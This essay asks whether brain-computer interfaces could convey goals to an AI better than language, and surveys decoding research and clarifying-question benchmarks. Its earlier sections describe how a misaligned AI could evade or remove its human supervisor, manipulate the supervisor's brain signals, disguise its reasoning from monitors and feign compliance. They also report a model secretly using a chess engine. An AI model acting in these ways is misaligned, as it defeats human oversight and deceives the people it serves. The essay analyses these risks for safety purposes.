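If an AI can know a goal without adopting it, people need to supervise it, and a brain interface might make them better supervisors. niplav doubts that this would help for long, arguing that most proposals for merging people with AI would only speed up interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its network and analyse its decisions. A brain interface would let them do this faster but would not give them a new method of control.

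A fixed gain in speed has a short life if the AI keeps improving. If the interface makes a person twice as good at supervising and the AI then becomes twice as capable, they are back where they started. More generally, if an AI's capability doubles every $d$ months, a supervisor who becomes $k$ times better gains

$$d \log_2 k \text{ months}.$$

With a doubling every six months, a twofold improvement gives a lead of six months, and a tenfold one gives about 20 months. The same devices might also speed up the researchers who make AI more capable, which would make the lead even shorter.

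This argument is weaker if a recording conveys something that typing can't. For example, a supervisor could pass on a vague sense that a plan was unfair, and a comparison of speeds wouldn't measure that benefit. niplav also concedes that enough extra speed can change what is practical. For instance, a person with an interface might be able to follow an AI's thinking in real time and object to a plan while the AI was still forming it.

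A person who can do that is an obstacle to an AI with other goals. niplav argues that a misaligned AI has a reason to remove any human who can change its goals or actions. Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability $p$ that the manager will change its goal. By its present standards, the future is worth $V$ if the goal stays the same and $V'$ if it changes. Removing the manager's influence at a cost $c$ is then worthwhile when

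$$p\,(V - V') > c.$$

The AI could remove that influence without violence. It could save its worst decisions for when the manager has the headset off, or argue that the hospital would run faster without a person involved. That argument might be true. niplav points out that once an AI outperforms people at most of a task, the person slows the pair down, and a hospital with an unsupervised AI may outcompete one with a merged system.

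All this assumes that the AI is a maximiser, a system that always picks the action that leads to the most of what it values. niplav adopts this assumption for convenience, because there is no satisfactory mathematical account of the alternatives, and that doesn't show that real systems work this way. An AI that stops once the waiting times are acceptable may gain nothing by getting rid of the manager, and a language model may not have one stable goal to protect. In either case, the AI might still resist its supervisor in some situations, but having the wrong goal wouldn't by itself imply that it would. The experiments on reward hacking don't settle whether real systems are maximisers, since a model can learn to cheat without maximising anything.

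### When the brain signal becomes the target

The obvious way to make an AI adopt the manager's goal is to reward it when the manager's brain shows satisfaction. But satisfaction depends on what the manager sees as well as on what happens to the patients. Let $w$ be the real state of the hospital, $m$ what the AI shows the manager, and $b = f(w, m)$ the manager's brain activity. A decoder turns $b$ into a score $s(b)$, and training favours actions that raise

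$$s(f(w, m)).$$

The AI can do this by improving $w$, which takes surgeons and operating theatres, or by improving $m$, which takes a favourable progress report. The report could be true and still mislead, for example by opening with a photograph of a grateful patient every morning and mentioning the cancelled operations on a later page. Rewards that use error-related potentials have the same weakness.

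A more accurate decoder wouldn't remove the problem, because the manager really would feel satisfied. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof that almost any stand-in for a true objective can be exploited, meaning that some change in behaviour will raise the stand-in and lower the true objective. The proof covers every possible way of behaving, including many that no real system would find, so it doesn't show how bad the exploitation will be. But a capable AI that spends all day with one person is well placed to find out what pleases them.

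Rewarding the absence of distress can also go wrong. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a wish-granting machine with an Emergency Regret Button. The machine avoids, at almost any cost, a future in which the user presses the button. When the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls on them before they can press it, so the machine has succeeded. Similarly, an AI that lost reward whenever the manager's brain showed alarm would do well if the manager went on holiday.

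With a read-only interface, the AI can affect the manager's brain only through the senses. A two-way interface adds direct stimulation, $u$, so that $b = f(w, m, u)$, and the AI might raise the score without changing anything in the hospital or on the screen. niplav thinks people would be especially bad at resisting this, because they have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech but none of manipulation that acts directly on neurons. niplav also thinks that limiting the link to a few bits and a few brain regions may not be enough, because the brain isn't divided into separate modules.

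Read-only links are clearly safer, but they don't rule out manipulation. niplav suggests that an AI could even arrange its internals to mislead a person inspecting them, for example by showing signs of suffering. A read-only link would also give the AI immediate feedback on which pictures and phrases worked on the person.

Some two-way devices don't need surgery. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI*, mention two sleep headbands already on sale that monitor EEG and respond with sounds meant to alter brain activity. They worry about AI models trained on large amounts of brain data. If such a model is optimized for speed or engagement, it may learn to nudge the user's moods or choices to serve that target. The user may not notice, and may even make up reasons for a choice the system steered. Users also can't see a misread brain signal the way they can see a mistyped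 word on a screen, and the system may act on it within milliseconds.

### Duties for a system that reads brains

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose giving these systems the duties that the law places on doctors and lawyers, who also hold power their patients and clients can't easily check. A duty of loyalty would forbid the system to put profit or third parties ahead of the user. A duty of care would require thorough testing, monitoring and support for the user's own decisions. A duty of confidentiality would limit who sees the brain data.

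They want to build these duties into the design. One model would decode the brain signals and propose actions, and a separate "guardian model" would check each proposal and block any that broke the rules. For example, an implant might detect that a paralysed person's brain is preparing to reach for something before the person is aware of deciding to. The guardian would let the system make a robotic arm more responsive, but not move it until the person consciously intended to reach. Further checks would look for gradual drift, including cases where a model invents signals to fill in for failing sensors.

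A guardian model is also a trained system, so it might understand its duties without adopting them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on people's ratings may appear to comply during evaluation and pursue something else later. They also propose independent reviewers and enforceable legal duties, which would give a company reason to behave well whatever goals its AI had. These safeguards should work better against a company that profits from nudging its users than against an AI that has learned to deceive the company as well.

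Loyalty to the user is also an awkward standard for the hospital, because the patients bear the consequences rather than the manager who wears the headset. A perfectly loyal system might protect the manager's peace of mind, privacy and career while patients waited longer.

### Replies

Defenders of direct transfer can answer that some apparent cheating is misunderstanding. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to show its "ability" at chess against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what one can work out by one's own thinking. Astra stopped using the engine in all five new attempts, and lost. Five attempts are few, but if Astra had still been using the engine half the time, the chance of it not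 doing so in any of the five would be about 3%. A clearer goal changed what the model did, as defenders of direct transfer would hope, but one written paragraph was enough to clarify it.

*EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found much more reward hacking on programming problems where the tests didn't match the instructions. That result is harder to interpret because some of those tests required an arbitrary answer that an honest program was unlikely to produce. The models may have understood the problem and cheated because an honest solution would probably fail.

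Another reply is that specification matters even though it isn't sufficient. Suppose an AI gets the goal right 60% of the time and pursues a goal it has got right 90% of the time. It then does what the manager wants in 54% of cases. If it got the goal right 90% of the time, that would rise to 81%. But if the AI pursued the goal only 10% of the time, the same improvement would raise its success rate from 6% to 9%. Direct transfer therefore becomes more valuable as developers get better at making AIs adopt the goals they are given, and the low cheating rates of some recent models suggest that developers are making progress. However, a detailed reading of the manager's mind could do harm if the AI is badly misaligned, because the AI could also use it to work out how to manipulate the manager.

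Continuous correction could also help get an AI to adopt the goal. An AI that had learned to aim for a short list would reveal this the first time it deleted a name in front of the manager, and the manager's strong reaction could stop it before it deleted 400. The correction would happen during real work, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. It might be most useful early on, while the AI is still bad at hiding what it does.

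If the AI lost reward whenever the manager's distress set off the alarm, it might learn to delete names where the manager wouldn't see. Rogero reports a similar problem when developers used monitors of a model's written reasoning as part of its training reward. The model could learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating. The hospital could instead use the alarm to stop the AI and have someone find out what it was trying to do. That would put less pressure on the AI to hide the deletions, but an AI that already aimed to avoid interruption could still wait until the headset was off to delete them.

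## How much of a goal language loses

Even with an AI that pursues whatever goal people give it, direct transfer is worth the trouble only if words leave out a lot. The hospital manager may leave out something they have in mind, such as a dislike of deleting names, and a brain recording might recover it. But the manager may also leave something out because they haven't decided it yet, such as what to do about patients who have missed two appointments, and a recording can't recover a decision that hasn't been made.

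The two cases look the same from the outside because the instruction mentions neither matter. When Elon Musk complains that speech compresses thought, he assumes that the thought is already complete, so his complaint fits only the unsaid kind.

### How fast people speak, type and think

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains the calculation. A syllable carries 5 bits if guessing it is as hard as choosing among 32 equally likely ones, and 8 bits if it is as hard as choosing among 256. Multiplying the bits per syllable by the number of syllables per second gives the rate, so a speaker reaches 39 bits per second with 7.8 syllables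 a second at 5 bits each, or about 4.9 at 8 bits each.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrived at a lower figure of about 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general. They count the different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute:

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

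English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Hitting a key harder adds no information, since it doesn't change the text. The fingers don't seem to limit the rate. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a champion spends about 5.5 seconds memorising which of roughly $2^{65}$ arrangements it is in, a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

For speech at 160 words a minute, the same method gives 13 bits per second, a third of Coupé's figure. A likely reason is that one bit per character assumes a guesser who has read all the preceding text, while the syllable figures assume one with much less context. An AI that knew the hospital well could predict the manager's sentences even better, so the measured rate would fall further without any loss of meaning.

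Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could just use a telephone. They use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that people's inner lives are much richer than anything they can express. Someone could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though they could have them all at once. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist named in the paper's acknowledgments, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past this speed limit.

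The brain as a whole may work faster. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Even if he is right, this may not help the manager much, because such processes have little to do with a goal about waiting lists. For mental tasks, even the BCI company Paradromics accepts that there is a bottleneck. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article by Angle on the company's website, puts it at less than 50 bits per second.

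A more important objection here, from Jiang (2026) in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is that all these measurements come from people using their bodies in the ordinary way, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Nobody knows how large that stream is, if it exists.

The rate of communication doesn't measure how much information a goal contains. At 10 bits per second, ten minutes of conversation conveys 6,000 bits, and the manager's ideas about fairness may have taken thirty years to form. How much the manager needs to say also depends on what the listener already knows, because, as Jiang points out, a few words can draw on a lot of shared knowledge. A colleague could learn nearly everything from "Do it the way we did last winter," while a new employee could learn nothing from it. The rates are good evidence that a faster link wouldn't help a healthy person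 much, but they don't show whether words are too coarse to express a goal.

### Sixteen readings of one request

Suppose "get the waiting list down" leaves four things open. The AI doesn't know whether it may remove people without treating them, put quick operations ahead of urgent ones, penalise missed appointments, or pay surgeons to work at weekends. Each combination of answers is a different reading of the request, which makes sixteen. If all are equally likely, the AI needs

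$$\log_2 16 = 4$$

yes-or-no answers, which the manager could give in under a minute. The request itself has 25 characters, so by Zheng and Meister's method it carries about 25 bits. That would be plenty to choose among sixteen readings, but those bits went on other things, such as the fact that the manager was talking about a waiting list at all.

Real readings are not equally likely. Perhaps one has a probability of 70% and the other fifteen have 2% each. The average uncertainty is then

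$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 15 \times 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 2.05 \text{ bits}.$$

The AI could first describe the most likely reading and ask whether it was right. Usually it would need only that question, and on average it would need about 2.2. If it acted on the most likely reading without asking, it would be right 70% of the time. But asking is well worth a few seconds if that reading allows deleting records and one of the unlikely readings forbids it.

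Nobody gives the AI a list of sixteen readings, either. A neighbouring hospital might offer to take 200 patients, and the manager might or might not count that as getting the waiting list down. None of the four questions covers this, so the AI could ask them all, get honest answers and still choose wrongly. It would have to notice that something was missing before it could ask about it. A brain decoder that picked from the same sixteen readings would have the same problem.

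### What asking recovers

Researchers have tested this mostly on AI agents that write software, where it is easy to check whether the result works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 descriptions of real software problems and had a language model remove much of the detail. Another model played a user who had the full description. When the prompt required agents to ask this user questions, their success rates rose by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full descriptions.

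The agents hardly ever asked questions on their own. When Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it didn't ask about 44% of the incomplete descriptions. Strong encouragement reduced this to 18%, but Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that somewhat newer models also varied a lot. In 100 sessions each with incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

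Two later tests show how much depends on whether someone tells the agent to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or muddled three to five details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, choosing ones that an agent couldn't guess, such as how short a "quick pit stop" in a motor race has to be. Agents could question a simulated colleague, but had to realise for themselves that they needed to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. It told agents to settle the important details with a simulated client before starting, after which they had to work alone.

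| Test | Model | Success with nothing missing | With details missing, able to ask | With details missing, unable to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 49% | 6% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 39% | 5% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | Near zero, by design |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | Near zero, by design |
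| Trinh and colleagues, programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | Near zero, by design |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | Near zero, by design |

By asking questions, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 43 of the 69 percentage points it had lost because of missing details. A perfect reading of the client's mind could have added at most the other 26, because Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with the complete requirements. That would still be a big improvement, but better questions could recover the same points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the test, reached 67% by asking.

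The agents in Trinh and colleagues' test did much worse because they overlooked most of the gaps. In the programming tasks, every model asked about fewer than half of them. Models seem able to learn to ask about gaps. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking about the right things without asking too much, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on.

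The simulated clients were unusually helpful, though. Li and colleagues had a second AI check every reply for accuracy before the agent saw it, and a real hospital manager's replies wouldn't be checked this way. Even so, the agents sometimes misunderstood the clients, giving wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that had been fully explained, depending on the model.

An AI can also look for unstated preferences in a person's past behaviour. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for assistants that operate a phone, distinguishes between details that an assistant could infer from the user's history and those that only the user can supply. Last year's waiting list might show how the manager handled missed appointments, so the AI would not need to ask or use a brain scanner to find out.

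### Requirements that nobody had in mind

Some of what an AI needs to know was never in the person's head. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the feature would charge customers twice. A recording of the owner's brain would not have revealed this problem, because the owner sincerely wanted the feature and didn't know the payments had gone through.

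Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction lacked something that turned out to be necessary. An agent could have worked out about half of the useful later additions from the project itself.

They then built 64 tasks in which a simulated user didn't know some of the requirements but the agent could discover them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks when it had all the requirements in writing and 11% when it had only the user's partial instruction. The other leading models' scores dropped at least as much. After each failure, the user described what had gone wrong, such as a customer paying twice, and asked for a fix. By its fourth attempt, Sol had completed 30%. The most common mistakes involved evidence that was already available, as when an agent ran a check, saw the problem in the output and did nothing about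 it.

Because Liu and colleagues designed every task to have such a gap, these drops don't show how often users are in the shop owner's position. The 100 real conversations are better evidence of how often that happens, but they all concern software. Hospitals probably have plenty of similar cases. If 300 entries on the waiting list are duplicates, the manager would want the AI to delete them but wouldn't know to ask.

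### Goals that take shape in words

People often can't say what they want until they have learned more about the choice. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI's help. The AI asked about ten features, including price, neckline and material. The participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. When participants were unsure and asked for help, they went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. However, the researchers counted any written preference, so some people may have written something just to move on.

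Saracay and colleagues based a test with simulated shoppers on the same idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences, but after up to five rounds of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 28% of the time. Questions alone were not enough for shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features. GPT-5.2 succeeded with them 28% of the time, compared with 57% for shoppers who could answer anything it asked. None of the five models regularly volunteered explanations.

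Each simulated shopper had one correct item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, so in this test the preference exists before the conversation and only has to be uncovered. With real people, the conversation may partly create the preference, and different examples might have led to a different sweater. *AcCoRD* (2026), another test of how agents work with users, also includes preferences that direct questions can't bring out, because users discover them only when the agent shows them something relevant.

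The hospital manager might first say that anyone who misses two appointments should go to the back of the queue. Writing the rule down makes it easier to examine. A colleague points out that many of these patients never got the letter, and the manager changes the rule. A brain recording made before this conversation would have contained no settled view on missed appointments, or a worse one, and a recording made afterwards would add little to what the manager could now say in a sentence.

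Talking doesn't always produce a better goal. People can give a glib answer because someone is waiting for one, and they sometimes defend choices they never made. But a decoded thought is no more final than a spoken one. Jiang notes that a word can be active in the brain when it is only one of several the person might say, and that a preference can show up in a recording before the person is willing to stand by it. The person therefore still has to recognise and confirm the decoded thought, which means asking them a clarifying question.

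### Where words do worst

Images are hard to convey in words, however many questions the AI asks. No reasonable number of sentences would describe Musk's bouquet exactly, but he could show the AI a photograph, or choose among several pictures it had made and ask for changes. Similarly, a writer who can't describe their own style can give the AI ten old essays. A brain decoder would be worth having only if it captured something that the pictures or essays miss.

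Skilled movement, such as riding a bicycle, is even harder to describe, and it is also hard to transfer from a brain. According to Jiang, a pianist's brain activity would be useful to another pianist only if it fitted that person's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. It would presumably fit a robot's arm even less well. The robot might learn more from watching the pianist play, though the pianist's goal for a particular piece, such as making it slower and sadder, may be easy to state.

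People who can't speak or type have the greatest need for a brain implant. Many of them know exactly what they would say, so an implant that produces words would give them most of the ability other people have to state a goal. Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can speak, and dictation is simpler for them than surgery.

A stroke can damage language itself, and then a device that requires well-formed sentences may not help. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* describes a surgeon, Dr. G., in this position. When his doctors and researchers asked what he wanted, he managed to convey that he hoped to talk effortlessly with his wife, children and friends again, and to express emotion. He said no to being able to dictate notes on operations, because he had retired, but cheerfully said yes to having his words appear on a screen.

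## What brain decoding can read today

A hospital manager who can't put an idea of fairness into words would need a device that reads the idea itself. Today's decoders are most accurate at a much simpler task, reading the commands a brain sends to muscles. Their accuracy falls the further they get from movement. It is highest for attempted speech and typing, lower for silent speech, lower again for what people hear or see, and lowest for meaning. Nearly all the results concern movements or words. The closest any of these systems comes to reading a goal is guessing which target somebody wants to reach with a cursor or a robot arm.

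### Attempted speech

People who can no longer speak intelligibly can often still try to speak. The attempt produces activity in the part of the motor cortex that controls the mouth and throat, where surgeons can place electrodes. In the most accurate system so far, a neural network turns this activity into probabilities for English speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words.

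Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. The first four results below come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, and the last comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). Each result is from a single participant.

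| Year | Electrodes | Vocabulary (words) | Word error rate | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | On the cortex | 50 | 25.6% | 15 |
| 2023 | In the cortex | 125,000 | 23.8% | 62 |
| 2023 | On the cortex | 1,024 | 25.5% | 78 |
| 2024 | In the cortex | 125,000 | 2.5% | 32 |
| 2026 | In the cortex | 125,000 | 0.8% | 31 |

The last two rows describe the same man, who has ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. In that time he communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

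The figures in the table come from tests in which he copied sentences from a screen, and his daily use was less accurate. He marked 53% of his sentences as completely correct straight away, corrected another 13% himself, and rated 26% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, and if each word independently had a 99.2% chance of being right, about 92% of sentences that long would be completely correct.

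Much of the gap probably comes from how he spoke. He gradually switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster and took less effort, but the decoder was only 96.5% accurate in tests of silent speech. At that rate, about 68% of 11-word sentences would be perfect. He also used earlier versions of the decoder for most of the period. One sentence that he rated mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener can tell that something went wrong there, but an error is harder to spot when the sentence still makes sense.

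Decoding has worked much less well for other people. Yang and colleagues list a participant who had long been unable to speak and depended on a ventilator. The error rate was 22% with a 50-word vocabulary and 48% in the best session with an unrestricted vocabulary.

### Typing

Implants can also read attempted finger movements. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with two people, one with advanced ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Each letter on an on-screen keyboard corresponds to moving a particular finger up or down, or curling it (Mass General Brigham, *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*). The decoder needed as few as 30 sentences of practice, and a language model refined its output.

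Meta has tried to decode typing from outside the skull. In a 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* study, 35 healthy volunteers briefly memorised sentences and typed them while EEG or MEG recorded their brain activity. Meta's model, Brain2Qwerty, got 29% of characters wrong on average with MEG and 65% with EEG, as 张 (2026) reports in *脑机接口技术借AI实现脑活动转文字*. For the best participants, the error rate with MEG was 18%. An earlier version of the paper, *Brain to text decoding* by Levy, Zhang and colleagues, concluded from the model's errors that it depended on the brain's control of movement, although its handling of typing mistakes suggested that higher-level processes also contributed.

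*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. Nine people typed 22,000 sentences in total, and each was recorded for ten hours. The average word error rate was 39%. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports a rate of 22% for the best participant, with at most one wrong word in more than half of that person's sentences. Meta gives the accuracy of its method as 61%, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods.

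Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the recording time, whether from 10 to 20 hours or from 20 to 40, would add about the same improvement. Zhang and colleagues think more data could partly close the gap with implants, but the recording sessions would soon become very long.

The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that the system needs a room-sized scanner and can't work in real time, but Meta describes it as capable of real-time decoding. Portable MEG sensors may eventually help with the size problem, and The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that Meta's decoder did nearly as well with half the sensors.

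Finding people who would use it is a harder problem. According to *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding heard words, there is no clear path from typing-based decoding to patients who can't move their fingers. The typing implant shows that attempted finger movements leave a readable signal inside the cortex of some paralysed people, but MEG would have to pick it up from outside the head. Brain2Qwerty wouldn't save a healthy manager any typing, because they would have to type the instruction for it to be decoded.

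### Inner speech

The manager might prefer to say the words silently. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied this in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). When participants imagined a word, the pattern of activity was similar to when they tried to say it, but weaker.

Three of the participants then silently said sentences the researchers gave them. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for the man who uses a speech implant at home, and 24% and 33% for the other two. Two participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26% to 54%. All three preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked more natural.

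The similarity also means that a device for attempted speech may pick up thoughts its user wants to keep private. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder only on attempted speech, and it decoded inner speech better than chance. They also looked for inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce. When one woman memorised a sequence of three arrows, activity in her speech area carried some information about each arrow, probably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. When she had to remember a single arrow or a drawing of connected lines, the researchers couldn't decode the directions. While two other participants counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise.

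Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For attempted speech, they trained the decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence, and it then ignored inner speech without getting worse at attempted speech, though they tried this only on stored recordings. For inner speech, they kept the decoder locked until the user thought a particular keyword. In live tests with one participant, it correctly recognised whether she had thought it 98.75% of the time, apparently 79 times out of 80. A manager could use the same method to separate an instruction from a passing irritation, but would then have to decide to send each thought.

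Kunz and colleagues also asked people to think about things like a favourite food or film quote. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. The researchers didn't publish the decoded sentences because they couldn't tell whether these matched what the participants had been thinking. Anyone trying to decode free thought will have this problem, because only the person thinking knows what the thought was.

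Results also vary between people and between brain areas. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* describes two people with electrodes in an area towards the back of the brain. They silently said one word at a time from a set of eight, two of which were made up. The decoder identified the word 79% of the time for one person and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% by guessing.

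Inner speech is much harder to read from outside the head. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison of EEG and MEG in which accuracy at telling five silently spoken words apart was mostly little better than chance. In a reanalysis of several EEG datasets, only about 36% of participants produced statistically significant results, and scores were 2 to 39 percentage points lower than originally reported.

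### What people hear

Heard speech is easier to study because researchers know exactly which words a person heard and when. In one study that Yang and colleagues describe, a system using MEG identified the three seconds of speech someone had heard 41% of the time, choosing from more than 1,000 candidates that always included the correct recording. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a common test for newer systems, which are given the moment when a heard word began and must rank that word among fifty.

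In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues published a decoder that produces continuous text from fMRI instead of choosing from a list. Each fMRI image reflects all the words from several seconds of speech, so they can't be decoded individually, according to *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*. Tang and colleagues therefore used the recordings to guide a language model as it wrote. After 16 hours of training per person, the word error rate was still 92% to 94%. Matuschak calls this figure misleading because the decoder tries to capture the gist. The decoder also worked to some extent when people imagined a story or watched silent films.

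Yang and colleagues warn that decoders aiming for general meaning can lose a negation, a name or an intended action. The gist might be enough for a story, but if a manager thinks "don't delete anyone", the decoder needs to keep the "don't".

### Meaning

Tomoyasu Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025) describes a way to turn pictures in someone's mind into text. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner. A decoder translated their brain activity into the list of numbers that a language model would use to represent a caption for the video. Another language model then repeatedly changed words in a draft caption, and the system kept the changes that brought the caption's numbers closer to the decoded ones. The final captions were enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. The method also worked, less accurately, when people recalled a video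 from memory. It didn't depend on the brain's usual language areas, so it might one day help people who have lost language after a stroke.

When the manager pictures the woman with a new hip while typing, this kind of decoder might output "a woman is walking to the shops". That description leaves out the manager's wish that more patients could do the same.

In *Assembling the Mind's Mosaic*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to decode what they call semantic intent. Their system, BrainMosaic, treats the meaning of a sentence as an unordered set of concepts, so "I eat apples every day" becomes {I, eat, apple, daily}. It estimates the concepts from brain activity and finds the nearest words, and a language model then writes a sentence containing those words. They tested it on public EEG recordings and on one hospital patient with electrodes inside the brain, who silently said 515 everyday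 Chinese sentences.

For the patient, 66% of the decoded concepts were close enough in meaning to the right ones to count as matches. Li and colleagues also scored whole sentences by how close they were in meaning to the original, with 1 being identical. BrainMosaic scored 0.67. When they left out the language model and strung the concepts together in 50 random orders, the best order scored 0.55. The language model therefore added a good deal, but some of that was grammar that any sentence needs.

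The score of 0.67 is also less impressive than it looks, because a much cruder method, built on a classifier that only sorted sentences by topic, scored 0.60. Related everyday sentences apparently score fairly high for similarity on this scale.

An intent here is just the meaning of a sentence the researchers chose. A set of concepts also leaves out how they fit together. The set {treat, patient, not, remove, name} could mean "treat the patients and don't remove names" or "remove names and don't treat the patients". The language model would probably pick the first because it is more sensible, but that would be a guess about what the manager meant, not something decoded from the manager's brain.

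### How much of the output comes from the brain

A decoder multiplies the evidence from the brain by its prior. Suppose the manager silently says "cancel Thursday's clinic". The recording $x$ fits "cancel" three times as well as "change". But in the text the language model learned from, people change appointments nine times as often as they cancel them. The odds in favour of "change" are then

$$\frac{p(\text{change} \mid x)}{p(\text{cancel} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{change})}{p(x \mid \text{cancel})} \times \frac{p(\text{change})}{p(\text{cancel})} = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{9}{1} = 3.$$

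Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%, so the decoder outputs "change" with 75% confidence even though the brain signal pointed to "cancel". If the prior is accurate, this is the best guess and will be right three times out of four. But the manager sees only a plausible word and a fairly high confidence, with no sign that the recording and the prior pointed to different words.

More evidence can overcome the prior. A second independent recording of the same strength would make the two words equally likely, and a third would put "cancel" ahead by 3 to 1. A designer can also give the prior less weight. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, score each candidate sentence $y$ as

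$$\text{score}(y) = N(y) + \lambda L(y).$$

Here $N(y)$ adds up how well each word fits the brain recording, $L(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the whole sentence, and $\lambda$ sets the language model's influence. If $N$ is the logarithm of the neural evidence, $\lambda = 1$ gives the calculation above. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the 9 to 1 prior counts as only 3 to 1, and the two words score equally. Below 0.5, the decoder outputs "cancel". A low $\lambda$ makes it easier to send an unusual message, but lets more noise through.

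The prior matters little when the brain signal is strong. Gorenshtein and colleagues used 25 language priors to reanalyse 3,373 selections by 47 people with ALS. Each person had used a P300 speller, which flashes letters on a screen and detects the brain's response to the one the user wants. Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) reports that, on average, the prior accounted for 8.6% of the change in the letters' probabilities and the brain signal for the rest. Adding the prior corrected the letter in 4.4% of selections. These spellers gather evidence for one letter at a time, so the prior could matter much more in a decoder that writes whole sentences.

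A second study by the same team, reported in Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026), simulated a worsening signal by adding typing errors to messages and asked 20 language models to repair them. With no errors, the models changed the meaning of 2.2% of the phrases that people with ALS might store for later use. With 40% of characters wrong, they changed 60.3%. Even among repairs that the models rated at least 90% certain, 28% were unfaithful to the original. The best rule for when to edit or abstain still allowed the meaning to change in 18 out of 100 messages.

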